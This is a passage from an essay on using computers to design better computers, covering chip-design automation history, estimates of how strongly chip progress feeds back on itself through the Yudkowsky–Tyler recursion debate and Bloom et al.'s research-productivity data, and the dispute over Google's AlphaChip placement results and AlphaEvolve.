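Placement means choosing where the parts go. If the selector's four parts stand in a row, there are 24 possible orders. The order inverter, gate 2, gate 3, gate 1 needs six units of wire to link the parts, including the shared input *s*. The order gate 2, gate 1, inverter, gate 3 needs eight. Software can try all 24 orders, but 20 parts have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and trying them all at a million a second would take 77,000 years.

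Placement programs therefore settle for a good arrangement. Intel's engineers used TimberWolf, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, which starts with a rough arrangement and repeatedly tries random changes. It keeps changes that shorten the wires. Early in the run, it also keeps some that lengthen them, so that it doesn't get stuck with the first fairly good arrangement it finds.

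A routing program draws the wires. In one common method, the program divides the chip into a grid and explores outwards from one end of a wire, one square at a time, until it reaches the other end. It then traces the shortest route back and marks those squares as occupied. Earlier wires can block later ones, so people often had to complete the remaining connections. In IBM's system around 1980, software completed at least 96 percent of the connections on more than 90 percent of chips.

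Finally, rule-checking software looks for wires that are too narrow or too close together and compares the layout with the intended circuit. The result is a file of shapes for each layer, which a machine uses to make the masks. After the designer wrote one line, software could do nearly all the remaining work, though people also had to write the software and design the standard cells.

### An hour in 1980, years in 2000

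Case and colleagues report that IBM's programs, running on a large mainframe called the System/370 Model 168, took one to two hours to place and wire the circuits on a chip. Suppose it took one hour for a chip with 700 circuits, the most they list for that generation. By 2000, Darringer and colleagues report, IBM's software could handle chips with 40 million gates, about 57,000 times as many. How long the old mainframe would need for a chip that size depends on how fast the work grows with the number of gates *n*.

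| Work grows in proportion to | Time on the 1980 mainframe |
|---|---|
| *n* | 6.5 years |
| *n*^1.2 | 58 years |
| *n*² | 370,000 years |

Even the most favourable case is far too slow for a company that wants a new chip every two years. That case also assumes that the old computer could store the design, which would not have fit in its main memory.

At best, a thousand such mainframes sharing the work perfectly would finish in 57 hours. This supports Yudkowsky's reply, in the debate about Intel's engineers, that a firm with old computers could connect many of them. But each mainframe cost millions of dollars, and the bill would grow with every new generation of chips. So the calculation shows that design on this scale needs computers much better than those of 1980, but it doesn't show how much of the progress in chips came from having them.

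### What had to be in place

At least five conditions had to be met before computers could be used to design better ones. Engineers had to be able to write the design as data, and software had to be able to carry out some of the steps. The existing computer had to be big enough to represent its successor's design, and computing had to cost less than the people it replaced. Finally, the factory had to accept a digital design, so that nobody had to redraw it by hand. The table gives rough dates for the earliest clear examples.

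| Condition | Boards and cabinets | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Design written as data | Mid-1950s, as equations on tape | 1966 for mask patterns, about 1978 for the logic of Intel's processors |
| Steps that software can do | Mid-1950s for checking, placement and wiring lists | 1967 for wiring gate arrays, early 1980s for synthesis at Intel |
| Computer big enough | Mid-1950s, with the equations on magnetic tape | About 1980 for most of a processor's logic |
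| Computing cheaper than people | Mid-1950s for checking | Early 1980s for gate arrays and standard cells |
| Factory accepts digital designs | About 1960, with automatic wiring machines | 1966, with masks made from computer data |

All five conditions held for boards and cabinets by about 1960. They took longer to hold for chips, mainly because of the size and cost of computers. Fairchild had usable software in 1967, but running it was still too expensive. Better chips, most of them laid out by hand, made computing cheaper during the 1970s.

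Designers keep needing bigger computers because each new design is larger than the last. *Design Automation Technology Roadmap* (2015) notes that the IBM 7090, a mainframe that ran early design software, had only 32,000 words of main memory. That is about three and a half words per circuit for a design with 9,000 circuits, and about a third of a word per circuit for one with 90,000. Programmers had to keep most of the design on tape and invent very compact methods, some of which are still in use.

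Simulation runs into the same limit. Around 2000, an IBM workstation could simulate a system of eight Power3 processors, 128 million transistors in all, at ten clock ticks a second. At that rate, simulating one second of a processor running at 200 million ticks a second would take about 230 days. IBM therefore ran tests on hundreds or thousands of workstations at once and built computers just for simulation.

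Engineers also changed their designs to suit the software. Intel's first logic simulator failed in the mid-1970s because the 8086 used clever transistor arrangements that didn't match the simulator's standard gates. In the 1980s Intel moved to CMOS, where such tricks helped less, and could use standard cells for much of the 386. IBM added circuits to its chips so that software could generate tests for them more easily.

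These changes meant that less logic fitted on each chip. Case and colleagues describe a processor from 1973 whose hand-customised design fitted four times as much logic on a chip as IBM's more automated method, a difference of two doublings, or about four years of Moore's law. Advances in fabrication made this waste easier to accept, since a company with plenty of transistors can use some of them inefficiently if it finishes the design sooner. To that extent, progress in making chips allowed design automation to spread, as well as benefiting from it.

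### Growth before automation

Computing was already improving fast before engineers first used computers to design computers, so that practice can't have caused the early growth. Engineers designed the first electronic computers of the 1940s by hand, as well as the later machines that ran the first design software. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing power a given sum could buy was doubling faster in 1950 than in 1900.

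The record for chips is similar. The transistor counts below come from Gelsinger and colleagues, and the doubling times are calculated from them.

| Period | Intel processors | Transistors | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–78 | 4004 to 8086 | 2,300 to 29,000 | 1.9 years |
| 1978–85 | 8086 to 386 | 29,000 to 275,000 | 2.2 years |
| 1985–93 | 386 to Pentium | 275,000 to 3.1 million | 2.3 years |

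Growth in transistor counts slowed slightly in the 1980s, even though software took over much more of the design work. If automated design had started the take-off, growth should have sped up. The comparison is imperfect because engineers in the 1970s already used computers to simulate small circuits and store layouts. Transistor counts also don't measure other gains, such as fewer errors or better use of each transistor.

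Memory chips need little layout work because a designer can draw one cell and repeat it thousands of times. Their capacity grew from about one kilobit in 1970 to 64 kilobits around 1980, doubling roughly every twenty months. Improvements in fabrication could therefore drive rapid growth even where design took little effort. Processors were harder because people had to design much more of each chip separately.

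The loop more likely kept growth in processors going. Moore had worried in 1965 that design might not keep up with his forecast. At Lattin's rate of ten transistors a day, the Pentium's 3.1 million would have taken about 1,860 person-years to lay out. That estimate is too high because much of a processor is repeated memory. Regular structures could have cut it to about 155 person-years if they had saved as much as Lattin hoped. A large firm could have afforded that for one chip. But if transistor counts double every two years or so, growth cancels a twelvefold saving in about seven or eight years.

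When Intel developed the 386, design software did work that would otherwise have required many more people. Albert Yu, who managed the microprocessor division, wanted a new processor every two years and thought that only new tools could keep up that pace. The team used synthesis and automatic placement for most of the control logic, so its layout designers could concentrate on the few blocks where hand work helped most. The placement program ran on an IBM 3081, which IBM had designed with software running on the System/370, so the loop ran through two companies and neither had to make all of its own tools.

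Gelsinger and colleagues conclude that Intel could not have kept up by hiring ever more engineers. They may overrate the tools, which they helped build, but they give specific reasons for their conclusion. For the 486, Intel doubted it could find, train and manage a team much larger than the roughly 100 people it eventually used.

Chips remained difficult to design even with automation. *Large Chip Methodology* (1986), by Intel engineers, reported that complexity still made it hard to use all the transistors the factories could provide. In 1999 Greg Spirakis, who ran Intel's design technology group, wrote in *Designing for Success* that the company needed more than 100 software tools to produce a microprocessor. He cited an industry estimate that the complexity of chips was growing more than twice as fast as engineers' ability to design them.

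## How much design software sped up progress in chips

By the 1990s engineers could not design a large processor without computers, but that does not settle how much computers sped up progress in chips. Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 with Tim Tyler, a reader of his essays who believed Moore's law was already a self-improving process. Tyler said he would "happily adopt the mantle" of someone who claimed that advances in each generation of chips speed up progress towards the next.

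In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guessed that an eighteen-month doubling would take about a month longer if Intel's engineers worked with computers from 1998, and about a month less if they worked with computers from 2018. Tyler did not expect a large effect inside Intel either, but he called this "the wrong sum". He thought Intel's chips also help programmers at other firms write software that Intel then uses, help people publish information that Intel's staff read online, and help engineers design the screens and keyboards that Intel's staff use.

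A test that included these effects would have to limit everyone to the computers of 1998. Progress would probably slow by more than a month per doubling. But Intel would also lose the customers who need newer chips, so the test would combine the effect of having worse computers as tools with the effect of losing money from sales.

Tyler also argued that steady technological progress requires a self-improving system, but progress can stay steady without one if people keep adding more outside effort. Economists can measure whether people did this for chips.

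Part of the dispute was about what "recursive" meant. Hanson pointed out that it could mean either that growth accelerates or only that several factors promote one another in a loop, which need not make growth accelerate. Tyler was right in the second sense, since nobody denied that engineers use computers. For Yudkowsky, adding a recursion meant replacing a curve *y* = F(*t*), which depends on time, with d*y*/d*t* = F(*y*), so that the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. The curve *y* = *t*² then becomes d*y*/d*t* = *y*², whose solution goes to infinity in a finite time. Giving engineers better computers changes much less than this, because the engineers still think at the same speed.

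Two other readers disagreed about where computers matter. One, who had objected that old machines could not simulate new chips, added that better simulation had also helped engineers develop smaller circuits and run the factories. The other replied that the bottleneck was getting the smaller circuits to work reliably, and that a firm that managed this could probably get faster chips by reusing its old design. If so, even perfect design software would help little. Neither gave figures, but the chip industry had published some.

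### The $1.8 billion chip

The best-known estimate of what design tools are worth comes from ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Design* (2009). ITRS was the chip industry's joint forecast of its needs over the next fifteen years. It estimated that designing the hardware of a chip for portable consumer devices cost $15.7 million in 2009, and would have cost around $1,800 million, about 115 times as much, without the advances in design technology between 1993 and 2007.

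ITRS divided the chip's 31.6 million logic gates by the number a designer could complete in a year, then multiplied the result by the yearly cost of a designer and the software. At 1.2 million gates a year, the chip takes 26 designer-years, which works out at about $600,000 per designer-year. At that price, $1,800 million would pay for about 3,000 designer-years, so each designer would complete about 10,500 gates a year, which is close to ITRS's figure for 1995.

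Rather than spend $1.8 billion on designing such a chip, a company would have made a simpler one, copied the same circuits more often or filled more of the area with memory. Its loss would have been the difference in value between the two chips, so it would have lost at most $1.8 billion and probably far less. Converting this dollar estimate into months added to each doubling would also require knowing what companies would have done instead.

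ITRS asked the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest to measure designers' productivity and to estimate how much each advance had raised it. The gains in the last column are calculated from the productivity figures.

| Year | Advance | Gates per designer-year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 | |
| 1993 | Design teams do their own automatic placement and routing | 5,550 | 1.4× |
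| 1995 | One engineer does every step for a block | 9,090 | 1.6× |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 | 4.4× |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 | 1.4× |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from synthesis to layout | 91,000 | 1.6× |
| 2003 | Integrated tools for checking the logic | 125,000 | 1.4× |
| 2005 | Describing designs at a higher level | 200,000 | 1.6× |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 600,000 | 3× |
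| 2009 | Many identical cores on one chip | 1,200,000 | 2× |

Much of this has little to do with faster computers. Productivity rose 150-fold between 1990 and 2007, and reusing existing blocks accounts for a factor of about 18. The remaining factor of 8 includes the 1995 reorganisation of engineers' jobs. Without that, new software and more abstract descriptions account for about a fivefold gain. These factors overlap, because engineers need software to store old blocks, fit them together and check the result. But a company can reuse a block without a better computer than the one it used to design it, so most of the 115-fold saving is poor evidence for a loop in which better computers lead to better computers.

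The figures are also rough. ITRS gives the average growth in productivity as 39.6 percent a year, but a rise from 4,000 to 1.2 million gates over nineteen years is 35 percent a year. A Japanese working group estimated that designers in 1999 completed 360,000 gates of new logic a year, about six times the Gartner/Dataquest figure. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost*, Andrew Kahng, a UC San Diego professor who had worked on the roadmap for years, later put the cost of designing a similar chip in 2011 at about $40 million, or $7.7 billion without the advances of 1993 to 2009. His estimate raises the ratio from 115 to about 190, partly because it removes two more years of advances.

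Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011), a report on that year's Design Automation Conference, describes growing dissatisfaction with ITRS's cost chart. The report calls the data accurate, but several people at the conference had said the data came from one company and a single design, and speakers usually showed the chart without caveats.

ITRS, which produced the estimates, also wanted more spending on design. In the same chapter, it said that the industry invested more in manufacturing technology than in design technology, and warned that failing to develop new tools would break the industry's long record of progress. Factory owners had an interest as well. ITRS's *2001 Design* (2001) calls "fill the fab" the rallying cry for design technology, because a chip factory is so expensive that its owner needs enough designs to keep it busy. ITRS said that it prepared the roadmap without regard to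 commercial considerations. Its estimates may be right, but nobody had tested them by designing the same chip with and without the tools.

### The gap that engineers expected

During the 1990s the industry worried that design tools were improving too slowly. The National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997) describes a "design productivity crisis", in which the complexity of chips grew by about 60 percent a year and designers' productivity by about 20 percent. That year SEMATECH, a consortium of chipmakers, warned that what factories could make was growing by about 40 percent a year, while what engineers could design was growing by about 20 percent.

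The two versions differ more than they seem to, because growth of 40 percent a year means doubling about every two years, while 60 percent means doubling about every eighteen months. After ten years, a design team would have to be almost five times as large to finish a chip in the same time in SEMATECH's version, and almost 18 times as large in the other. Neither productivity figure came with a comparison of actual projects, and *Defining a Decade* presents its own as the consensus of a group of design experts.

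The crisis did not arrive as predicted. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, says that the industry never felt the effects. But Collett (2010), in *The rise and fall of productivity*, reports that design teams had been growing steadily. Ron Collett ran Numetrics, which had measured design productivity for more than ten years. He found that productivity was rising more slowly than the complexity of chips, and had recently been falling behind faster.

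Both could be right, because companies can close a gap by hiring people or by designing less of each chip from scratch. If productivity had grown by 20 percent a year from 1990 to 2009, it would have risen 32-fold, about a ninth of the 300-fold rise in ITRS's table. Reuse alone accounts for a factor of 18 in that table, which is more than enough to explain the difference. Reuse, more than any sudden improvement in software, probably kept the gap from becoming a crisis.

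These growth rates also limit how strong the design loop can have been. If computers improved by 40 percent a year and this caused all of the 20 percent annual growth in designers' productivity, then one percent better computers made designers about 0.54 percent more productive. With ITRS's growth of 35 percent a year, the result is 0.89 percent, but this counts all the gains from reuse as due to computers. Both results cover only one step in the loop. The strength of the whole loop also depends on how much designers' productivity affects the progress of chips, so either result has to be multiplied by that effect. Progress in chips also depends on fabrication.

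### Indispensable tools and weak loops

A better tool may help people only a little, even if they can't work without it. Suppose designing a chip takes 20 months of engineers' work and one month of waiting for computers to simulate and check the design. Each generation of chips takes twice as much computing to simulate and check as the last, while new methods keep the engineers' work at 20 months. The table shows total design time in months for three rates of progress in computers.

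| Generation | Computers stop improving | Speed doubles each generation | Speed quadruples each generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 | 22 | 21 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 28 | 21 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 52 | 21 | 20.03 |
| 7 | 148 | 21 | 20.01 |

If computers stop improving, design takes seven times as long by the seventh generation, and progress almost stops. If their speed doubles every generation, design time stays the same. Even if it quadruples, design time never falls by as much as a month. At the start, making computers one percent faster speeds up design by only about 0.05 percent, because faster computers shorten only one month in 21. This feedback loop can keep growth from slowing down, but it is far too weak to make growth accelerate.

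The reader who objected to Yudkowsky's test was thinking about taking computers away, and the example supports that objection. But it supports Yudkowsky on the effect of adding better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that losing or gaining ten years of progress in computers would make a difference of about a month either way, but the loss should hurt much more than the gain would help.

Yudkowsky replied that Intel would buy more of the old machines. How well this works depends on the share of its research budget that a firm spends on computing. If that share is 1 percent, doing the same work on machines a hundred times less efficient would cost as much as the whole present budget. If it is 0.1 percent, doing so would add only about 10 percent to the budget. Yudkowsky guessed that Intel spent little on computing compared with salaries and factories, though he said that someone would have to ask Intel.

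In ITRS's cost model, design software cost $99,301 per engineer in 1990, more than half of the $181,568 for the engineer's salary and overheads. That figure excludes computers, so a firm with old machines would not have to spend a hundred times as much on software. But firms probably would not have paid so much for software that saved their engineers little time.

Engineers' own work limits how fast they can design chips, so faster computers greatly speed up the design of the next ones only while engineers spend much of their time waiting for computers. Computers may well have sped up chip design a great deal in the years when simulating whole processors first became practical, and much less after that.

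### Eighteen times the research effort

Estimates of design cost leave out fabrication, and they can't show whether chips would have kept improving without a growing number of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured all the research behind Moore's law and found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as in the early 1970s.

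They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment worldwide. Because salaries rise over time, they divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of such people the money could have employed, although firms spent part of it on equipment. Less talented researchers count for less because they earn less. For output, they assumed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years throughout.

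By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while chips kept improving at the same percentage rate. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, the rate of improvement would also have risen 18-fold.

How much research productivity fell depends on which spending is counted. Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's research by the share of its patents that were about semiconductors, which for Intel was 75 percent in 1970 and 8 percent by 2010. Research productivity fell eightfold by that measure, 26-fold by a broader one, and 347-fold when only Intel was counted. The Intel figure is misleading because the company had just 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. A company that grows from almost nothing to the largest in its field will appear to need far more research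 for each doubling, even if the industry does not.

Bloom and colleagues discuss two ways in which they could be wrong. First, ideas from other fields, such as materials science, may have helped chipmakers. Such help raises measured research productivity, so it could exaggerate the decline in productivity only if there was more of it in the early years. Second, they may have missed some early research, which would make the rise in research effort look too steep. They tried to avoid this by including once-important firms such as Fairchild. However, their count of chipmakers and equipment makers seems to leave out companies that only sell design software, and including those companies' research would make the rise steeper.

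Nintil, a blog that reworked the data, objected to the choice of firms. Intel dominates the spending, and the list includes companies such as Broadcom that may never have made a record-setting chip. From 1996 to 2015, Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold while its rival AMD's rose only 2.4-fold, yet AMD later improved its processors much faster. Perhaps Intel had become worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. But AMD could learn from Intel's work, and it came to rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips.

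Nintil therefore looked only at TSMC and the equipment makers, which make chips or the machines for making them but do not design chips. Their spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about eightfold after adjusting for wages. Adjusting for consumer prices instead gave nearly the same result. Nintil admits that using American wages for firms in Taiwan and Europe is questionable, but concludes that no reasonable selection of firms would make the decline in research productivity disappear. The check also shows that research became less productive in fabrication, so the difficulty of designing large chips can't be the only cause of the decline.

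### What the decline implies for the loop

We can convert these results into rough loop strengths. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled 21.5 times, an increase of about three-million-fold, while research productivity fell 18-fold. If productivity fell by the same percentage for each one percent increase in transistors, that percentage was 0.19. The loop strength is 1 minus this number, or 0.81. The table gives loop strengths for the other measures, calculated the same way.

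| Research counted | Fall in research productivity | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 0.86 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 0.81 |
| Broader measure | 26-fold | 0.78 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 0.61 |
| TSMC and equipment makers, 1995–2015 | 8-fold | 0.70 |

All of these are below 1. The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work, some of the extra effort was wasted, and the difficulty of each doubling rose less than 18-fold. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues consider halving the growth of research effort, which they call an extreme adjustment. With that adjustment, the strength is 0.90, still below 1.

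A strength of 0.81 is much higher than the near-zero figure that Yudkowsky's guess implies, but his guess covers only the computers on engineers' desks. The estimate from research spending includes every way in which past progress in chips helped or hindered later progress. Engineers learned from earlier chips, used better software and ran it on faster machines, but they also used up the easier improvements. The data give only the combined effect, so they can't show how much the software added. Even with the software's help, that effect was too small for growth to sustain itself.

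Nintil asks why the difficulty of research should grow faster than the power of researchers' tools. A modern particle collider is far more complex than the Curies' laboratory, but its builders have computers and better materials. The blog doesn't give an answer. For chips, at least, difficulty seems to have grown faster, since the 18-fold fall happened even though engineers had better tools.

If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, a loop strength of 0.81 means the number of transistors would have grown an estimated 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold. That is ten doublings instead of more than 21, and the tenth would have taken over seven years. More than half of the doublings therefore depended on the growth in research. This is the main problem with Tyler's argument from steady progress, because progress in chips was steady only while the industry kept spending more.

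Tyler could reply that revenue from chips paid for the extra research. If growth in chip sales caused all of that extra research, the money route added the missing 0.19 and brought the total to exactly 1, which fits the steady exponential growth. The industry as a whole would then be self-sustaining, much as he described, but without acceleration. But sales also grew because the world economy grew and people found new uses for computers, so the money route probably contributed less than 0.19.

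Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a stricter test for recursive self-improvement: each system in a series must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Progress can speed up in calendar time without passing this test if people share knowledge better or put more resources into the work. Chips fail the test if a comparable improvement means another doubling, since that took 18 times the effort by 2014. They pass easily if it means another million transistors, because each doubling adds many more transistors than the last. A doubling is the better unit for Moore's law, but it is less clear that it is better for measuring what people can do with chips.

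### Later estimates, and the distance to the threshold

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the researcher Tom Davidson's estimate that the return to hardware research is about 5.2, with a range from 4.3 to 7.1. The estimate is based on data on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022. It means that research effort has to grow by one percent a year to keep computing power per dollar growing by 5.2 percent a year. Data from Bloom and colleagues give a return of about 5.1, since research effort grew by 6.8 percent a year and transistor counts by 35 percent (continuously compounded). The agreement gives some support to both estimates, though they cover overlapping years and measure progress differently.

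A return well above 1 doesn't prove that the loop is strong, because it assumes that research effort keeps growing. If effort is constant and twice the effort gives twice the progress, a return of 5.2 corresponds to a loop strength of 1 − 1/5.2, or 0.81. *GATE* assumes that doubling the effort speeds up progress by only about a third, which raises the strength to 0.92. *GATE* also allows the parameter behind this figure to be ten times larger or smaller, so the strength could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.99. It can't exceed 1, because the model assumes some diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Bloom and colleagues, describe the strength for semiconductors as "well below 1", which fits the lower estimates but is rather too confident for the higher ones.

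We can also use the return to work out how much more computers would have to contribute before growth accelerated. Suppose that one percent better computers had the same effect as *e* percent more researchers, on top of whatever help computers already give. Growth accelerates if *e* is greater than 1 divided by the return. This threshold is 0.19 for a return of 5.2, and between 0.14 and 0.23 for Davidson's range. Yudkowsky guesses that a hundredfold better computer sped up Intel's progress by 6 percent, which corresponds to an *e* of about 0.012. Computers would have to add roughly fifteen times that to reach the threshold. If they did all the research, as in his story about researchers who run on their own chips, *e* would be 1, far above the threshold.

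A threshold of 0.19 is lower than one might expect, since it does not require computers to replace engineers entirely. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalises the condition to several fields that help one another through their research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological loops between fields, together with the economic loop in which higher output pays for more research, outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of research in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough.

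We can learn little about the past of chip design from that simulation, because design software took over tasks such as placement and checking but never automated a whole field of research. Engineers still decided what to build and developed the new manufacturing processes. But the simulation does support Tyler's complaint that looking only at Intel was the wrong calculation. Automation too limited to matter in one field can matter when several fields speed each other up, and an experiment inside a single company would leave out most of that effect.

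## AI systems that design chips

Chip design software in the 1980s and 1990s followed methods that programmers had written out in full. Some newer systems learn part of the method by practising. Since 2020, Google has used one of these systems, AlphaChip, to help design its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips that train and run its AI models.

### Placement as a game

AlphaChip does one step of chip design, which is placing the macros, large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays. The open-source processor Ariane, a common test case, has 133 macros and about 100,000 standard cells.

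AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the task to a game that starts with a blank grid. The program puts down one macro at a time. When all of them are in place, a simpler program spreads clusters of standard cells around them, and the layout gets its score. The score is based on a cost, with lower values better:

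cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

Density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and congestion measures how crowded the wire paths are. All three are quick estimates. The actual wire length, power use and circuit speed are known only after other software has routed every wire.

AlphaChip practises on blocks from earlier TPUs before it lays out a new one, which its developers call pre-training. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that, on the Ariane processor, a version without pre-training took 48 hours to produce a layout nearly as good as the one the pre-trained version produced in 6.

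AlphaChip helps lay out TPUs, and each generation of TPU helps the next mainly by supplying more layouts for AlphaChip to train on. Better TPUs do not make this loop run faster. In the published experiments, AlphaChip trained on 16 graphics processors, with 512 other processes collecting experience, and it is a separate system from the AI models that TPUs run.

### Chips that used AlphaChip

The AlphaChip project began in 2018, according to Sequoia Capital's interview *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. Google first sent AlphaChip layouts to the factory, a step called tape-out, in August 2020, for 10 blocks of the TPU v5e. It used 15 layouts in the TPU v5p in September 2021 and 25 in the next TPU, Trillium, in October 2022. In 2024 it adopted seven for Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres. Goldie and colleagues recall that it took a long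 time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the usual measures.

These counts show that Google's engineers found the layouts good enough to use, but not how much worse the TPUs would have been with layouts from people or commercial software. The closest evidence is a blind test Google ran in May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing where they came from, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1, with ties on the rest. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts. Google has not named the commercial programs because their licences forbid public comparisons.

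CHIPS Alliance's *How Google is Applying Machine Learning to Macro Placement* reports Google's claim that AlphaChip did the placement for TPU v4 within 24 hours, compared with six to eight weeks for an engineer. The wires were 3 percent shorter, but the layout broke 23 more design rules.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's researchers published the method in *Nature* in 2021. They compared it with human experts, an academic program called RePlAce, and simulated annealing, the method of random changes that TimberWolf used in the 1980s. Most of their test blocks came from TPUs, so nobody outside Google could repeat the comparison.

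In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce AlphaChip's method on designs that Google had not supplied. In *The False Dawn* (2023), Markov combined their results with those of an unpublished study from inside Google and concluded that AlphaChip did worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. He repeated the criticism in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2024).

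Goldie and colleagues replied that Markov had co-written the unpublished study without disclosing it, and that a Google committee had found that the study's data did not support its claims. *Nature* investigated the original paper and, in September 2024, let it stand with an addendum. The investigation did not test AlphaChip on chips that other people can examine.

They replied to Cheng and colleagues that the 2023 test had left out pre-training, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and stopped some of the training too early. They added that the test used older manufacturing technologies, with features of 45 and 12 nanometres, while Google's blocks had features smaller than 7 nanometres.

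Cheng and colleagues then repeated the test for *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a peer-reviewed paper from late 2025. They used the pre-trained model Google had released, collected experience with 256 processes, doubled the recommended amount of training and added 7-nanometre designs. They also improved the simulated annealing program, which now runs 80 searches in parallel and periodically replaces them all with copies of the best eight.

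The table gives their results for one design, a processor called BlackParrot with 220 macros, in 45-nanometre technology. The timing shortfall is the total lateness of signals across the whole circuit. In the computing times, one graphics processor counts as ten ordinary processors.

| Method | AlphaChip's cost measure | Wire length (metres) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
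| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.97 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.15 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Commercial program (Cadence) | 1.02 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 1.26 | 25.9 | 322 | |

Lower is better in every column. The human layout is the worst of the five by AlphaChip's own measure, but its wires are 22 percent shorter than AlphaChip's and its signals are the least late. In the 7-nanometre version of the same processor, the human expert's wires were 27 percent shorter.

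This was one of nine cases, covering three designs in each of three technologies. AlphaChip had a smaller timing shortfall than simulated annealing in six of them, but annealing had shorter wires in seven. The commercial program had the shortest wires in eight. On Ariane, the 2019 version of the Cadence program already produced wires 13 percent shorter than AlphaChip's, which addresses a complaint by Goldie and colleagues about comparisons with commercial software released years after their method.

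The cost measure may be part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues made 30 layouts of Ariane and compared their costs with the final results. Their correlations imply that, in any pair of layouts, the one with the lower cost had shorter wires about 70 percent of the time but a smaller timing shortfall only about 55 percent of the time, which is little better than chance. Goldie and colleagues had already argued, correctly, that a weak link between the training measure and the final result is common in machine learning, since language models are also trained on a rough substitute, predicting the next word. But a language model's makers can use other tests to show that it is useful, while AlphaChip often lost on the other tests of its layouts.

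The evidence on pre-training was mixed. On three versions of Ariane, AlphaChip took about as long to reach a good layout with pre-training as without it. On an artificial design made of four copies of Ariane, with 532 macros, it succeeded only with pre-training. Simulated annealing still produced wires an estimated 12 percent shorter, in 10 hours compared with AlphaChip's 189.

Most people in this dispute have a stake in it. Andrew Kahng helped write RePlAce, Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Goldie and Mirhoseini later drew on their work on AlphaChip to found a company. The updated test is still the best public evidence, because anyone with the software licences can repeat it. Its results make it hard to believe that AlphaChip is generally better than other methods.

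Google could still be right about its own chips. Google trained AlphaChip on TPU blocks, and a new TPU block probably resembles those more than BlackParrot does. Cheng and colleagues could not test this without Google's designs. A former chair of a professional group for design automation, quoted in Communications of the ACM, was troubled by Google's reluctance to use public benchmarks, since companies can run them without revealing their own designs. Goldie and colleagues replied that they had published results on Ariane and a public contest benchmark, and that no open benchmark exists for the most advanced manufacturing processes.

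The two sides also report very different times for human designers. Google's engineers needed six to eight weeks for a TPU layout. In the updated test, human experts spent less than 12 hours on each design, and AlphaChip took 36 to 113 hours of computing. Engineers on a commercial chip probably revise a layout many times as the rest of the design changes. If so, much of the time Google saved would come from repeating the work quickly, and a fast commercial layout program could save that time too.

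### AlphaEvolve

In 2025 Google DeepMind described a more general system, AlphaEvolve, in a white paper. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a piece of code, automatic tests score each version, and the models start the next round from the best versions. Because Gemini trains and runs on TPUs, better TPUs can make this system better, which was not true of AlphaChip.

AlphaEvolve's contribution to chip design was small. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google's engineers checked the change and adopted it for an upcoming TPU. According to the white paper, ordinary synthesis software found the same improvement at a later stage, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

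AlphaEvolve had clearer effects on software. It made a piece of low-level code used in training Gemini 23 percent faster on average, which shortened the whole training run by 1 percent. Code that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time, so this piece must have accounted for only about 5 percent of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up widely used code for a step called attention by up to 32.5 percent. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. That is a lot of hardware, but it equals only about a week of progress if computing power doubles every two years.

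All these figures come from Google, and outsiders cannot repeat measurements made inside its data centres. Each also describes a single gain, like the bond that pays $500 a year, unless AlphaEvolve keeps finding others of similar size.

### From a page of requirements to a layout

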